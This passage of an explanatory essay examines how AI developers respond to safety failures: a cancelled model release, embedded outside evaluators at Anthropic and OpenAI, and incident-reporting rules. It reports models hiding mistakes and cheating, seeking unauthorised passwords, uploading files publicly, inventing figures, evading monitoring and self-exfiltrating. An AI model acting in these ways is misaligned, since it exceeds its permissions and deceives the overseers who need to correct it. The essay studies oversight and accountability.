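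Tests before release can still prevent other harm if the developer acts on the results. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and permissions (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). The cancellation does well on all three criteria because it kept an agent that overstepped its limits away from customers, anyone could see that OpenAI had not released the model, and the company lost sales and time. But outsiders could not check how dangerous the model was or whether OpenAI still used it internally.

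The cancellation may also have cost OpenAI less than it seems, because another rogue agent would have been especially damaging two months after the Hugging Face break-in. To take invented numbers, if the release would have earned $300m but carried a 10 per cent chance of a scandal costing $4bn, the expected cost of the scandal was $400m, so cancelling left OpenAI $100m better off on average. If the same scandal would have cost only $1bn before the break-in, its expected cost would have been $100m, and OpenAI would have released the model. Blame for one failure could therefore make a company more careful with its next product.

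According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after the recent incidents to improve safety. Slowing down probably hurts a developer more than publishing any document does, because its rivals can catch up. But outsiders can't check how much either company slowed down, because they don't know how fast it would otherwise have trained its models.

### Evaluators inside the company

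Outsiders who work inside a company can see how it trains, tests and monitors its models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators such access, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI, but the two companies then acted differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team has six researchers and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

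| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, offices and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Some internal models and training processes, within a set scope for each assessor |
| Contact with staff | Staff encouraged to share information | Apollo can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved |
| Internal chat | – | No access to Slack |
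| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories | Apollo can publish the limits of its access |

Some of the details about OpenAI come from NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but says it does not meet Altman's promise.

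The narrower access could still uncover important faults. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. The team will look at training, testing and internal use, which is where the Hugging Face break-in happened. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation. OpenAI has also widened its monitoring of its models after METR reported gaps.

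METR has already disagreed publicly with Anthropic as a result of its work there. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator that existed only for show would have had little reason to publish this disagreement.

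Most people still have to trust METR's account. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to say when Anthropic had done so and whether the missing information mattered. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the information removed from METR's related report on the pace of Anthropic's research, the company refused to supply it. In a letter to the committee, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, said the information could help other developers speed up, and acknowledged that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

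Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the arrangement cannot work. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties could not legally audit a company, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could end the arrangement whenever it liked. After this criticism, METR published its disagreement with Anthropic's assessment, which counts against the idea that it is too close to the company to contradict it. But Anthropic could still end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot send a government examiner away for writing an unwelcome report.

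### Reporting failures before anyone is hurt

Outsiders can learn from near misses only if they hear about them. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models did things such as hiding mistakes, looking for passwords they had no permission to use, and uploading files to the public internet. In one, a model invented earnings figures it could not find. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, the earliest incident dated from the previous October, about 11 months before the public heard of it.

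OpenAI also introduced a procedure for future cases. Any employee can report a case and appeal to senior leaders if managers decide not to disclose it. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. The deadlines are voluntary, and complex cases involving other companies can take longer. Many security experts told Axios that basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents, so reporting would be valuable if it led companies to fix common weaknesses.

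OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face break-in and asked two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. Their analysis was 91 pages long, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. Many of the key events happened in that week. The public would have learned more about the decisions that made those events possible if the analysis had covered a longer period.

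Three sets of rules now require or will require some reports:

| Rules | What developers must report | Main deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily | Serious incidents | From 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harm |

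The rules focus mainly on failures that have already hurt someone. California's law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1bn in damage. The theft of a model and the loss of control over one also count, but only if someone dies or is injured. The fourth, which requires no injury, is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

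That last category could cover a near miss such as the Hugging Face break-in, since the agents hid their cheating and OpenAI was testing their hacking skills rather than their honesty. But the developer has to decide whether the risk of catastrophe rose materially, and Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that people who escaped harm in a near miss tend to underestimate that risk. Most of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed in September would probably not qualify, so its voluntary procedure covers more than the law does.

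The EU's code also focuses on actual harm, such as deaths or damage to health and property. But it requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including cases in which a model copies itself out of the company's control. Regulators could then learn of such a case before the model injured anyone.

Mandatory reports could reveal patterns that no single company can see. If the same fault causes one small failure a year at each of five developers, each may dismiss it as a fluke, but an agency that receives all five reports can tell that the fault is common. California keeps the reports confidential and plans to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Confidentiality makes reporting less embarrassing, somewhat like the protection for airline pilots, but it does not stop a victim's lawyer from demanding the same facts in court. SB 53 also requires large developers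 to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, since system cards may not cover these risks.

### Why developers take costly steps

Blame for the Hugging Face break-in partly explains the timing of OpenAI's disclosures. Executives at other AI companies publicly demanded more details within days, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI promised a technical report. Within about ten weeks of disclosing the break-in, OpenAI had published the report, revealed the six older incidents and cancelled a release. It had known about at least some of those incidents for months, so new information alone does not explain why it disclosed them then.

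Outside evaluation began before the break-in, however. METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025, and a METR researcher later spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems and found several weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed another risk report in May 2026 and expected Anthropic to update the public version. The break-in may have led companies to give evaluators more access.

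OpenAI gave its evaluators less than Anthropic did, even though OpenAI faced the Senate inquiry and the lawsuit. If blame were the main cause, the opposite should have happened. Blame may matter less than a company's values or habits, or it may make a company more secretive, since anything an evaluator writes down could help someone who sues.

Competition helps to explain why Anthropic weakened its framework. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make promises on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". But rivalry may also have spread a costly safety measure, since Altman made his promise about evaluators after Anthropic had made the same one. The industry's shared reputation, which Trout pointed out, is another reason for Anthropic to act after OpenAI's accident, because a public that fears AI agents in general will not blame only one company.

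Companies wrote compliance frameworks because California and other governments required them, but Mowshowitz says that no one was forcing OpenAI to admit assessors. Both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent evaluators, though a pledge leaves them considerable freedom over the terms. Developers may have made the pledge partly to avoid stricter laws.

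Employees' values are harder to test. Someone who cares about safety may persuade a company to delay a model or fix a fault that nobody outside hears about, and such hidden work would be the best evidence that the company was not acting for show. Public measures are easier to study but could have several motives. A developer would invite evaluators whether it cared about safety, feared blame or wanted to impress regulators.

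Whether OpenAI renews its pilots will be better evidence of why it started them than their announcement was. Transluce's project lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, so OpenAI will have to decide when the Hugging Face break-in is no longer news. If it extends them and widens access, blame alone is a less likely explanation. If there has been no other incident and it lets them lapse, public attention was probably an important reason for starting them.
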